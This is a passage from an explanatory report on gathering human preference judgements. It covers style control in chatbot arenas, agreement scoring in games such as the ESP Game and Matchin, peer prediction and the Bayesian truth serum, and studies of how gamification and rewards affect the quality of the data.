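Randomising sides doesn't correct for the effect of an answer's own features, such as its length and formatting. Scale AI, a data company, runs a chat app that sometimes asks users to compare two answers. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that the left answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other, and only 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The two figures don't add up to 100% because some comparisons ended in ties. Users also preferred answers with more Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and lists.

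Arena's method for dealing with this, called style control, dates from 2024, when the research group LMSYS ran the site as Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding four style differences to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

As before, a and b are the models' scores. The four z values measure how far A's answer exceeds B's in tokens, lists, headings and bold passages. Each g is a coefficient for how strongly the matching difference affects the vote. A computer finds the scores and coefficients that together best predict the recorded votes. The adjusted scores predict how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, so that every z was zero.

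Each z starts as the difference between the two answers on one measure, divided by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the four measures to make their coefficients comparable. Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold type (0.019). If two models were equally strong, the one whose answers were longer by one rescaled unit would therefore win 56% of the votes. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

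The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking of August 2024:

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Length held fixed | Formatting held fixed | Both held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control can't separate useful detail from padding, because both add to the same token count. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual, the calculation attributes those wins to length, so a model whose extra length is all useful loses as much as one that repeats itself. LMSYS describes this as a limit of its own method, giving the example that an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning step by step, and the voter may have liked the explanation.

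Scale AI's treatment of loading time shows how holding a factor fixed can go wrong. Its users tended to prefer the slower answer, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, so Scale AI held loading time fixed when ranking models. This moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from 2nd place to 7th, or to 3rd when length and formatting were also held fixed. But in Scale AI's comparisons, Claude models that reasoned first did better on difficult prompts than those that did not, so holding loading time fixed may have removed some of the credit for better answers.

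The coefficients also depend on the task. In August 2025, LMArena, since renamed Arena, reported in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style had different effects for answers based on web searches. It went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard while it studied those effects. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

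An adjustment corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone, after finding that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell in the ranking. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

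Experiments can separate detail from padding better than regression can. A collector could take one answer, write a second version that adds only repetition and a third that adds a useful example, and let voters compare each with the original. The first comparison measures the appeal of length alone. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting for this reason. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji took a related approach, asking crowd workers and experts to judge answers with deliberate flaws.

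Length-adjusted scores are a better guide to which model gives more substantive answers, while unadjusted scores better predict which model people will pick in a similar interface. Correcting the public ranking for length doesn't change the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes can still learn to prefer long answers.

### Ties, "both bad" and small screens

Offering a tie lets honest voters say they see no difference, but Zhou found that it also gives careless voters an easy way out. The result depends on how the collector counts the ties. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 20 call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves 60 to 20, a log-odds gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 70 to 30, a gap of 0.85. If there were no tie button and those 20 people all leaned slightly towards A, the split would be 80 to 20 and the gap 1.39. A collector who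 stores ties separately can report both of the first two figures.

Scale AI offers two tie buttons, "both good" and "both bad", but its ranking counts either one as half a win for each model. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent the distinction, because it depends only on the gap between two scores and has no threshold for an acceptable answer. The distinction is still useful to developers, because a prompt that draws many "both bad" votes needs better answers, and training on the winner of such a pair teaches the model to imitate a bad answer. However, users have a fourth button to read and, on a phone, less room for the answers.

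A skip button can bias the data if people use it after reading the answers. They are likely to skip the pairs they find hardest to judge, and the remaining votes will then exaggerate the differences between models. Scale AI avoids this by letting users decline a comparison only before the answers appear.

Two long answers don't fit side by side on a phone, so the voter has to remember one while reading the other. The Moral Machine's phone version showed one outcome by default, and visitors tapped to see the other before deciding. This layout could bias voters towards whichever output appears first. As with left and right placement, collectors can randomise the order, record it along with the device, and estimate the bias separately for phones and computers. They could instead show long answers only on computers, but would then lose the votes of people who use only a phone.

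## Scoring players when no answer is correct

Players expect a game to keep score, but a question of taste has no right answer to give points for. Games usually use agreement scoring instead, which gives a player points for choosing the same answer as another player.

### The ESP Game

Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University put the ESP Game online in August 2003. They wanted labels for images on the web because search engines at the time could find images only through the text around them. Their 2004 paper, *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, describes how the server pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same image. Each player types words that the other can't see. Once both have typed the same word, they score and move on to the next image. They have two and a half minutes for 15 images and earn a large bonus for finishing all of them.

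Players are told only to "think like each other", never to describe the image. But the two strangers have only the image in common, so the easiest word to agree on is one that describes it.

The word a pair agrees on becomes a label for the image and a taboo word, which later pairs see beside the image and are not allowed to type. If the first pair agrees on "man", the next pair has to agree on another word, so the image ends up with several labels. The game retires an image for a few months when pairs can no longer agree on a new word and keep passing on it.

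In four months, 13,630 people produced nearly 1.3 million labels for 293,760 images. Each pair of players averaged 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock could have given one label to each of the 425 million images in Google's index within 31 days. The labels were also good. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 people who had not played to judge 20 images, each shown with six of its labels. On average, they said they would have used 5.1 of the six words to describe the image, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with it.

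Google licensed the game and ran it as Google Image Labeler from 2006 to 2011. Within a month of launch, some players were typing words such as "carcinoma" and "congenita" regardless of the image. Players could see their partner's words at the end of a round, so the trick spread, and Google eventually blocked the words. Von Ahn and Dabbish had foreseen this kind of cheating and gave the example of a large group agreeing to type "a" for every image. They proposed watching for a sudden drop in the time pairs took to agree, then matching the cheaters with recordings of earlier, honest players so that typing "a" would never score.

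### Why players settle on common words

Even honest players have a reason to avoid precise words. Someone who recognises an oak gains little by typing "oak", because the partner is more likely to type "tree" or "green".

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) proved that the scoring rule rewards this behaviour. In its model, each image has a set of possible words, some more common than others. A player first chooses between low effort, which brings to mind only the more common words, and high effort, which draws on the whole set. The player then decides what order to type those words in. Every match earns the same points, so players want to match as early as possible.

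Jain and Parkes showed that it is an equilibrium for both players to make little effort and type the most common words first. If one player does this, the other does worse by doing anything else. The result holds for any word frequencies, unless all the words are equally common. It doesn't depend on players being lazy, since the first version of the proof, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* (2008), included no penalty for high effort. The model leaves out taboo words, which force players towards less common words as an image is reused.

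The equilibrium changes if players would rather match on a rare word than match early. Typing the most common words first is then always a mistake, and typing the rarest first becomes an equilibrium. High effort also becomes an equilibrium if word frequencies follow the usual pattern of English and each word is worth a fixed number of points more than the next more common word. A designer could encourage players to prefer rare words by awarding more points for them. But nobody knows in advance which words fit a new image, so Jain and Parkes suggest adjusting the points later, as more people play.

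Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, showed how predictable the labels in Google's version were. They wrote a program that played without looking at the image. For each word w in its vocabulary, it calculated

P(w) × P(s₁ | w) × P(s₂ | w) × …

Here P(w) is the share of all labels that are w. The taboo words on the screen are s₁, s₂ and so on, and P(s₁ | w) is how often s₁ was already on an image when players added w. The program typed the words with the highest values first. When the taboo words were "car" and "suv", it tried "wheels" and "vehicle", then matched its partner on "truck".

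Over 205 games, the program matched its human partner on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word, which implies a match on only about a tenth of the images without taboo words. The program therefore depended on earlier players having looked at the image. The result still means that most new labels added little to the old ones.

Google had tried to encourage specific words by varying the points for a match from 50 to 150. This barely changed the best strategy. When Robertson and colleagues had the program play for points instead of matches, it chose the same first word 95% of the time. They proposed awarding points in proportion to −log₂(p), where p is the probability their model gave the word. A word with a probability of 1 in 4 would earn 2 units, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 would earn 10. They did not test this on players.

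Taboo words were meant to make labels more varied, but they may also have made them more alike. In *Don't Look Here*, Bodoff and Vaknin (2013) had 40 volunteers play one of two versions of the game. One version displayed the taboo words, while the other revealed a taboo word only when a player typed it. When the taboo words were visible, players' words were slightly closer to them in meaning (0.21 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the final labels for each image were more similar to each other (0.24 against 0.17).

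With so few players, the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is also unclear. The taboo words may have influenced players without their noticing, or players may have used them as hints about what their partners would type. Either would be a good reason for a preference game to hide earlier votes until a player has chosen.

### Matchin: guessing what a stranger prefers

Matchin applied agreement scoring to preferences. Severin Hacker and Luis von Ahn built it to rank images by how much people like them, and published their results in 2009. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the long-term aim was for image searches to put the best-looking pictures first.

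In Matchin, two players see the same two images, and each clicks the one they think their partner would prefer. They score if they click the same image. Asking about the partner's preference suits this scoring rule because players can follow the instructions and score well. If the game had asked for players' own favourites and still rewarded agreement, anyone with unusual taste would have had to choose between answering honestly and scoring points.

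The disadvantage is that each click records a player's prediction of what other people like. A player who loves black-and-white photographs should still click the sunset if most people like sunsets. When players predict well, most of them click the more popular image, which is enough to rank search results. But the margin of clicks measures how easy the popular choice was to guess, so it can't show how many people prefer the other image. The ranking can also be wrong if players share a false belief about what most people like. For example, 90% of them might click the sunset when only 45% like it better.

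The game attracted tens of thousands of players and collected millions of judgements. Hacker and von Ahn compared several ways of turning these into a single ranking, including Elo ratings and TrueSkill. Elo, which comes from chess, moves points from the loser to the winner after each comparison, with more points moving when the result is a surprise. Recent results therefore count for more, which makes sense for chess players, who improve, but not for pictures. TrueSkill, developed at Microsoft for online games, also tracks how uncertain each rating is, which helps when some images have had far fewer comparisons than others.

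A single ranking can't reflect differences in taste, so Hacker and von Ahn also designed a collaborative filtering method for pairwise comparisons. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly, as film recommendation systems do. It can rank the same images differently for different people.

They also found that they could predict a player's gender with high probability from choices among a specially selected set of images. This can work even if each pair of images divides men and women only moderately. Suppose that in each of nine pairs, men choose a certain image 65% of the time and women choose it 35% of the time. If the nine choices are independent, guessing "man" for anyone who chose the image men prefer in at least five pairs, and "woman" for everyone else, is right 83% of the time. Players can therefore reveal personal information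 without meaning to, through a few choices that seem harmless.

The finding is surprising because men and women in Matchin were trying to predict the same crowd of random partners. Many players probably used their own taste as a guide to their partner's, or ignored the question and clicked the image they liked. Men and women may also have different ideas of what strangers like. Matchin's clicks therefore mix preference with prediction, and we can't tell from the clicks alone how much each contributes. A designer could estimate this by asking a random group of players to pick their own favourite, with no points for agreement, and comparing their votes with those of the other players.

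### How agreement erases a minority

Suppose 70% of players prefer A to B. Players are asked which one they prefer, but they score a point for matching a random partner's answer. If everyone else answers honestly, a player who prefers B scores 0.3 points on average by saying B and 0.7 by saying A. Players who prefer A already do best by saying A. If everyone reasons this way, every recorded answer is A, even though 30% of players prefer B.

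The designer couldn't detect the problem from the scores, since perfect agreement looks like excellent data. The Bradley-Terry model couldn't give A and B finite scores, because A would have no losses. Even if only half of the players who prefer B switched, A's share would rise from 70% to 85%, roughly doubling the gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores from 0.85 to 1.73.

Players can also end up unanimous on pairs with no clear favourite. Preferences vary in strength, and *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models people who have such graded information but can give only two answers. Each person picks a threshold and gives one answer if their information falls above it and the other if it falls below.

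For example, suppose positive numbers represent a preference for A and negative numbers a preference for B. The average is 0, and players expect a partner's preference to be about half as strong as their own. If everyone says A above 0 and B below it, nobody gains by changing. But suppose players begin to say A whenever their number is above −0.2, perhaps because A is on the left. A player at −0.3 then expects a partner at about −0.15, who would say A, so this player should say A too. In fact, every player above −0.4 should now say A. Once players do that, the threshold moves to −0.8, and it keeps falling until nearly everyone says A. Agreement scoring can therefore turn a slight bias in the layout into a large majority for one answer.

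Designers can test whether rewarding agreement changes how players vote by giving a random half of the players points for agreement and the other half a fixed reward, then comparing their votes on the same pairs. If A wins 70% of votes with the fixed reward and 85% with agreement points, the scoring rule is the likely cause of the difference. Another warning sign is that experienced players agree much more often than new ones.

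Awarding more points for the less popular answer, as Robertson and colleagues suggested for labels, solves only part of the problem. Suppose 70% of players prefer A and 30% prefer B, and that agreeing on A earns 1/0.7 points while agreeing on B earns 1/0.3. If everyone answers honestly, either answer earns one point on average, so players who prefer B neither lose nor gain by saying so. But if all the players learn to say B, each earns about 3.3 points every time.

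### Peer prediction

Peer prediction tries to reward honest answers with the highest score, even when nobody can check the answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It works because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Someone who had a bad stay at a hotel, for example, has reason to think other guests did too.

The software turns each player's answer into a prediction about a partner's answer, then pays the player according to how good the prediction was. One suitable rule is

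score = ln P(partner's answer | player's answer)

where the probability is the one the software calculates from the player's answer. Suppose everyone knows that half of all pairs split 90 to 10 in favour of A and the other half split 50 to 50, but not which kind this pair is. On average, 70% of people prefer A, as before.

A player who prefers B was probably shown a 50-50 pair. Half the players prefer B in those pairs and only a tenth do in the others, so the odds are five to one. The chance that a random partner also prefers B is therefore 5/6 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1, or 43%. If the player prefers A, the chance that the partner prefers B is 24%, by the same calculation.

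The software makes these calculations too, predicting a 43% chance that the partner will answer B if the player answers B, and a 24% chance if the player answers A. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, players earn the highest average score when the prediction matches what they believe. An honest answer produces that prediction, so honesty is the best strategy if the partner is also honest. The scores are negative, but a game can add the same number of points to each without changing the incentives.

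The assumptions are demanding because the designer has to know how often each kind of split occurs and the players have to hold the same beliefs. Frongillo and colleagues add that the usual guarantees rest on the assumption that people have only a few possible pieces of information, but that real people's information is richer than the answers they can give.

Players can also do well by ignoring the question. If everyone always says A, each player scores ln 0.76, or −0.28. A single player who switched to B would score −0.57. Honest players would average −0.59, so a group that agrees to say A scores higher than a group that tells the truth.

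### Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, published by the psychologist Drazen Prelec in 2004, doesn't require the designer to know in advance how opinions are likely to divide. Each player chooses an answer and predicts what share of players will choose each one. Marginal Revolution's *Bayesian lie detectors* (2004) uses a choice between two paintings as an example and quotes Prelec's observation that people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how many others share it.

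A player who chooses answer k scores

ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

In the first term, xₖ is the share of players who chose answer k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares players predicted for it. The second term compares the player's own prediction, pⱼ, with the actual share, xⱼ, for each possible answer j, and adds up the results. This sum is zero if the player's predictions are perfect and negative otherwise. The positive number α sets how much predictions count.

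The first term rewards answers that are more common than players predicted. Suppose 40% of players choose B, but the average prediction was 30%. Everyone who chose B scores ln(4/3), or 0.29. If 60% choose A and the average prediction was 70%, everyone who chose A scores ln(6/7), or −0.15.

Players who prefer B tend to expect more support for B than the rest of the crowd does, so they should expect B to beat the average prediction. The table below applies all three scoring rules to the earlier example, in which a pair splits either 90 to 10 or 50 to 50. It shows the average score a player can expect in a large group when everyone else is honest. The truth serum scores include only the first term, because the second doesn't depend on which answer the player chooses.

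| Scoring rule | Prefers B, says B | Prefers B, says A | Prefers A, says A | Prefers A, says B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Peer prediction | −0.68 | −0.77 | −0.55 | −0.63 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.45 |

Only agreement scoring gives players who prefer B a reason to lie. But the truth serum relies on strong assumptions. It requires many players who share the same background beliefs, treat their own taste as evidence about everyone else's, and expect the others to be honest.

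It would also be awkward in a quick game, because players would have to answer two questions instead of one and couldn't see a final score until enough other people had voted. Some would lose points for honestly choosing the more popular picture, as in the 60-40 example, and few would understand why.

### Tests with real people

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Participants played a repeated game against each other in real time, and a statistical model inferred their strategies from their actions. Players learned to coordinate on answers that carried no information, even under payments that removed some of these uninformative equilibria or made them unattractive. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently truthful.

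Repeated play probably made the profitable strategy easier to find. People who answer five questions and leave may never discover it, but a popular game with regular players is more like the experiment. The users who typed "carcinoma" into Google Image Labeler found a similar strategy on their own.

The truth serum has done better in surveys. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested it mainly by asking people which items they recognised, when some of the items were invented. People claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items when their pay depended on their truth-serum score. This is good evidence that the method can discourage exaggeration, but weaker evidence that it makes people more honest about their tastes. People may exaggerate to seem knowledgeable, but they have less reason to lie about which picture they like.

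Scoring rules of this kind are more useful when people have a reason to lie. *Paying for the Truth* describes an experiment in India in which farmers reported on their neighbours, knowing that the reports would determine cash prizes, so a farmer could help a friend by exaggerating. The researchers tested peer prediction alongside payments based on checking the reports later, but answers to a question of taste can't be checked.

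### When to pay nothing for the answer

Someone comparing two pictures in a game usually has no friend to help by lying, and an honest answer takes no more effort than a dishonest one. Gao and colleagues warn that peer prediction may do harm under these conditions. The designer should then give the same reward whichever picture the player chooses, and can still use test questions to reward care, as Zhou did in *GameLabel-10K*.

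A fixed reward works less well when an honest answer takes effort, because players get the same reward for tapping a button without reading two long chatbot answers. In theory, peer prediction could help by rewarding players more if they read before they choose. But if players can earn just as much by agreeing to press the left button, peer prediction will make the data worse. Test questions are simpler to explain and harder to exploit in this way.

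Votes need more protection when players care about the result for reasons outside the game, such as having made one of the pictures. Keeping those players from voting on the affected pairs is usually easier than designing a payment that outweighs their interest.

A designer can keep the guessing in Matchin by asking two separate questions. Players first choose their own favourite and then predict which picture most other players chose. Only the prediction earns points, and it has a right answer once enough people have voted. The designer should score it against other people's votes, so that players can't improve their score by changing their own. Predicting what others chose might still influence how players vote on later pairs, so a random group should see only the first question.

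## Choosing what players earn

Games usually reward players with points, levels or a place on a leaderboard, while some apps offer money or free use of AI models. In experiments, these rewards often increase the number of answers people give, but the evidence that they improve the quality of those answers is mixed, and several studies have found that quality fell.

### Points, levels and leaderboards

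In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) tested three common game elements separately. They asked 273 people to tag 15 abstract paintings with words that described the paintings' emotional content. Each painting appeared for five seconds, and then people typed as many tags as they liked. They told everyone that the tags would help research. The software randomly gave each person one of four versions of the task.

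The plain version had no game elements. The second gave 100 points for each tag and showed a running score. The third added a progress bar, with new levels at 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points. The fourth replaced the progress bar with a leaderboard of four rivals who held those same scores. The researchers had invented the rivals so that every participant had the same chance of overtaking them. Afterwards, two raters judged how well the tags fitted the paintings, and the participants rated how interesting they found the task.

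| Version | Tags per person | Quality of tags (1 to 3) | Interest in the task (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| Levels | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Leaderboard | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |

Points raised the number of tags by 19%, levels by 35% and the leaderboard by 39%. The differences in quality and interest were small enough to be due to chance. Levels and leaderboards probably did better than points alone because they gave people a target. The plain group averaged 54 tags, so the targets at 10 and 30 tags were easy, but the one at 60 may have led many people to type a few more.

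Tag quality was low in every group, since a rating of 1 meant that a tag did not represent the painting's emotional content at all. Players had no incentive to write better tags, because a bad tag earned the same 100 points as a good one. People who typed more tags also tended to type worse ones, though Mekler and colleagues couldn't tell whether typing more was the cause. They also warn that the effect of game elements may wear off as the novelty fades, and their participants spent only about 22 minutes on the whole study.

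Extra answers from the same person are less useful for preferences than for tags. A person's fifth tag may describe something new in a painting, but a player's five-hundredth vote mostly adds detail about that player's taste. A leaderboard for the most votes would encourage a few enthusiasts to supply more of the data. It could also change who plays. Alaghbari, Mitschick and colleagues (2021) warn in *A User-Centered Approach to Gamify the Manual Creation of Training Data* that leaderboards may demotivate less competitive users. In Mekler and colleagues' experiment, levels did about as well as a leaderboard without making players compete. A preference game could use levels and stop awarding progress after, say, 30 votes a day.

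### Comparing a game with the plain task

A full game changes a task more than an added score does. In *Trading accuracy for enjoyment?*, Gundry and Deterding (2022) built a game to collect language data and compared the game with an equivalent linguistics experiment. They designed the game to avoid the usual threats to data quality, registered their plans in advance, and ran the comparison twice, with 96 and then 136 participants.

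The game was more enjoyable than the plain version, by 0.70 standard deviations in the first study and 0.73 in the second, but its data was less accurate, by 0.68 and 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random player would enjoy the task more than a random participant in the plain version about 70% of the time, and would be less accurate 68% of the time in the first study and 61% in the second. Players were still more accurate than random guessing.

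*Game On?* (Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier comparisons that also found that games reduced quality. In 2016, Carlier and colleagues turned outlining objects in pictures into a game and found that the outlines were much worse, apparently because people concentrated on playing. In 2022, Walter and colleagues added game elements to a paid task of labelling 3D models. Workers labelled more and made more mistakes than those on the plain version, although the increase in labelling shrank with repetition.

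Gamboa and colleagues added game elements to a paid task without changing the task. Workers looked at five pictures per session and decided whether a box drawn on each one contained a car or part of one. They earned 10 cents a session and could do up to three sessions. The gamified version had experience points, badges, a progress bar and some choice over the training. In a first study with 89 valid participants and a second with 470, gamification had no significant overall effect on enjoyment, accuracy or the number of sessions completed.

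This result is weak evidence on whether badges can keep people voting for months. The typical worker on the plain version already completed all three sessions, so game elements had little room to increase participation. The task was also easy. The second analysis covered 293 people who did the plain version but only 177 who did the gamified one. If the gamified version drove more people away, those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

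Other studies have found that games improve quality. *Measuring the Effect of "Bottom-Up" Gamification* cites an image-labelling study by Feyisetan and colleagues in which points, badges, levels and leaderboards lowered costs and improved accuracy. *From Players to Participants* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which gamifying a task raised agreement between raters from poor to moderate. The raters may have agreed more because they paid more attention, or because they picked up the same cues from the game.

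*From Players to Participants* also describes the Great Brain Experiment, in which 20,800 people played short versions of classic psychology tests. Their results resembled those of a comparable laboratory study, because the large sample averaged out much of the noise.

Krohmann, Rank and colleagues (2025), in *Quest for quality*, reviewed 56 articles on gamified annotation for AI training and concluded that knowledge of how to design such systems is still largely immature. Most of the articles present one working system, and the effects of game elements depend heavily on the task and the people doing it. Few of these tasks collect preferences. The closest case Gamboa and colleagues describe is a 2024 study in which people judged image quality. Immediate feedback made the task more pleasant and the answers faster, without affecting performance.

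A designer therefore can't assume that a result from another game will carry over. The designer can test the game directly by giving a random tenth of players the same pairs in a plain version, for the same reward. If those players do better on the test questions, the game is distracting players. If both groups do equally well on them but vote differently on the other pairs, the game may be influencing which outputs people choose.

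### Why speed pays

Some of the loss in quality may come from scoring that rewards speed more than accuracy. Suppose a careful player gives 3 answers a minute and gets 90% right, while a rushed player gives 12 and gets 60% right. With one point for each right answer, the careful player earns 2.7 points a minute and the rushed player earns 7.2, almost three times as many for much worse data.

Taking away points for wrong answers can reverse this. If each wrong answer costs c points, then per minute

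careful player: 2.7 − 0.3c

rushed player: 7.2 − 4.8c

The careful player and the rushed player earn the same amount, 2.4 points a minute, when the penalty c is 1 point. When the penalty is 2 points, the careful player earns 2.1 points a minute and the rushed player loses 2.4.

A penalty of 1 point may still be too low, because some players will tap even faster. Someone who gave 30 answers a minute and got 55% right would earn 16.5 points and lose 13.5, finishing ahead of both. In general, a player who is right with probability p gains nothing on average from an answer when

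c = p / (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.5, a player with 60% accuracy earns nothing on average, however fast they tap. A penalty of 4 points does the same at 80% accuracy, but it would also hurt honest players who find the questions hard. In Zhou's mobile game, the average player got 74% of the test pairs right and would have lost about 0.3 points per test answer under the 4-point penalty.

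All of this works only for test questions, because a preference has no wrong answer. A game that penalised unpopular choices would be using agreement scoring.

Penalties on test questions can still encourage care on the preference questions, provided players can't tell the two apart. If one question in five is a test, both players' earnings fall to a fifth of the figures above, and a penalty of 1 point still makes their earnings equal. But players who learn to spot the tests can slow down for those and rush through everything else. Tests easy enough to have an undisputed answer may also be easy to spot.

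A minimum time per question avoids some of these problems. If the game accepts one answer every 20 seconds, players can give at most 3 answers a minute. At the same accuracies as before, the careful player still earns 2.7 points a minute, but the rushed one earns only 1.8. No penalty is necessary, and the limit covers the preference questions too. However, a timer doesn't make anyone read, and 20 seconds would annoy people choosing between two simple pictures. Zhou suggests recording how long players spend on each answer, which would help a designer set a minimum for each kind of question.

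### Can a reward make people less willing?

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (2025) that AI developers rely too much on outside rewards. People who start a task out of interest may lose that interest as they come to see the task as something they do for the reward, an effect the researchers call crowding out. The platform then has to pay more and check work more strictly to maintain quality. Workers respond by looking for the quickest way to get paid, which now includes having an AI model do the task. Santy and colleagues say developers should use rewards sparingly and make the activity itself worth doing.

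Their main experimental evidence is a 1973 study by Lepper and colleagues of preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. The researchers promised one group a reward for drawing and gave it to them, gave a second group an unexpected reward, and gave a third group nothing. Later, when no reward was offered, the children who had been promised one spent significantly less time drawing than the others. Raters also judged the drawings made for a promised reward slightly worse.

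Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Santy and colleagues offer two explanations. People may infer their motives from their own behaviour, so a child who drew for a prize may conclude that the prize was the reason. Or a reward may make an activity feel less like a free choice. Both explanations fit the results from the second group, because a surprise reward can't have been the reason for drawing.

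The experiment is relevant to volunteers who already like contributing. Old Weather, a project to transcribe Royal Navy ships' logbooks, attracted more than 16,000 volunteers between 2010 and 2012, according to *oldWeather1&2*. Core contributors interviewed for the University of Sheffield's *Old Weather* described the work as a useful and interesting leisure activity, and one did it in the evening while listening to the radio. A small payment per page could lead them to see it as badly paid work. But these were some of the project's keenest volunteers, so their answers don't show what might have kept the people who left.

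The 1973 experiment is less relevant to people who had no interest in the task before they were rewarded. Many players of a war game who label pictures instead of watching an advert would never do it without a reward, so they have little interest for the reward to reduce. The experiment's clearest result also concerns what children did after the rewards stopped. A collector who needs votes for only three weeks may not care whether players would continue without rewards afterwards.

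Santy and colleagues cite several studies, including Ho and colleagues (2015) and Laux and colleagues (2024), as evidence that higher pay leads to more effort and better contributions. But they argue that pay is not always the main cause of good work, and point to Wikipedia, where people contribute without it. The two findings are compatible because higher pay can improve the work of people who came for the money, even if introducing pay can put off people who came for other reasons.

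Mekler and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Cerasoli and colleagues, which combined many earlier studies and found that outside incentives strongly predicted how much people did. Interest in the task predicted quantity only moderately but was linked to higher-quality effort. This matches the results for the tagged paintings, where game elements increased the number of tags but not their quality. The game elements also didn't reduce people's interest, so incentives don't always crowd it out. But Mekler and colleagues measured interest right after the task and did not test whether people would have continued once the points disappeared.

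Santy and colleagues equate quality with "naturalness", meaning that people behave as they would in ordinary life, without artificial constraints or incentives. Part of their argument follows from this definition, which makes paid answers lower quality almost by definition. The definition is reasonable for recording everyday conversation, but a paid vote can still be careful and honest. To find out whether payment makes votes worse, a collector needs a separate measure, such as accuracy on test questions or how well the votes predict what unpaid people choose.

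Santy and colleagues propose games as one solution, because people play them for enjoyment and game designers control the rules. Yet they write that, to their knowledge, "no sustained data collection effort through games exists in machine learning", which weakens the proposal. The ESP Game was fun, free and popular, but it did not last. Paid platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk have supplied AI researchers with data for many years, despite the faults Santy and colleagues describe.

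They give several possible reasons. AI researchers rarely know how to design an engaging game, interests differ between people and cultures, and the data a developer needs may not be what makes a game fun. Games have lasted longer in other fields. They cite examples such as Foldit, a puzzle game about the shapes of proteins. These projects show that people will contribute for years without pay, but each offers a subject that its players find interesting, which a stream of unrelated picture pairs may not. Gundry and Deterding's game was more enjoyable but produced less accurate data, so enjoyment doesn't guarantee good data even while people keep playing.

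Santy and colleagues also suggest thanking or rewarding people only after the task, so that they don't start it for the reward. The results from the second group of children support this for a first surprise reward. But regular players would soon learn to expect another, and the reward would become an ordinary payment. A one-off gift at the end of a project avoids this.

A designer could repeat the 1973 study inside an app. One random group would earn coins for voting for two weeks, a second would receive the same coins as a surprise at the end, and a third would receive none. For the following two weeks, nobody would earn anything. If the first group then voted less than the third, the coins had reduced their willingness to vote without a reward. If the third group hardly voted from the start, players had little such willingness to begin with, and the designer needs some kind of reward.

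### Free access and cash: the case of Yupp

Another way to avoid rewarding each answer, according to Santy and colleagues, is to collect data from a product that people already want to use. Their example is robot vacuum cleaners, which gather data on people's homes while cleaning them. An arena works similarly by giving visitors free answers from strong AI models. Visitors with a real question have a reason to read the answers, and they gain nothing by inventing questions.

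Free access can attract votes without credits or badges, as compar:IA shows. But we can't tell from its vote totals how carefully people voted, or whether a reward would have produced better votes. Testing the effect of a reward would take an experiment in which only some visitors, chosen at random, earn one.

Yupp offered users both free access to AI models and money. Pankaj Gupta and Gilad Mishne's start-up opened to the public in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). It offered over 500 models at launch. Users typed a request, saw answers from two or more models side by side, chose the one they preferred and said why. In return they earned credits, which they could spend on more requests or exchange for money. Yupp sold the resulting preference data to AI companies.

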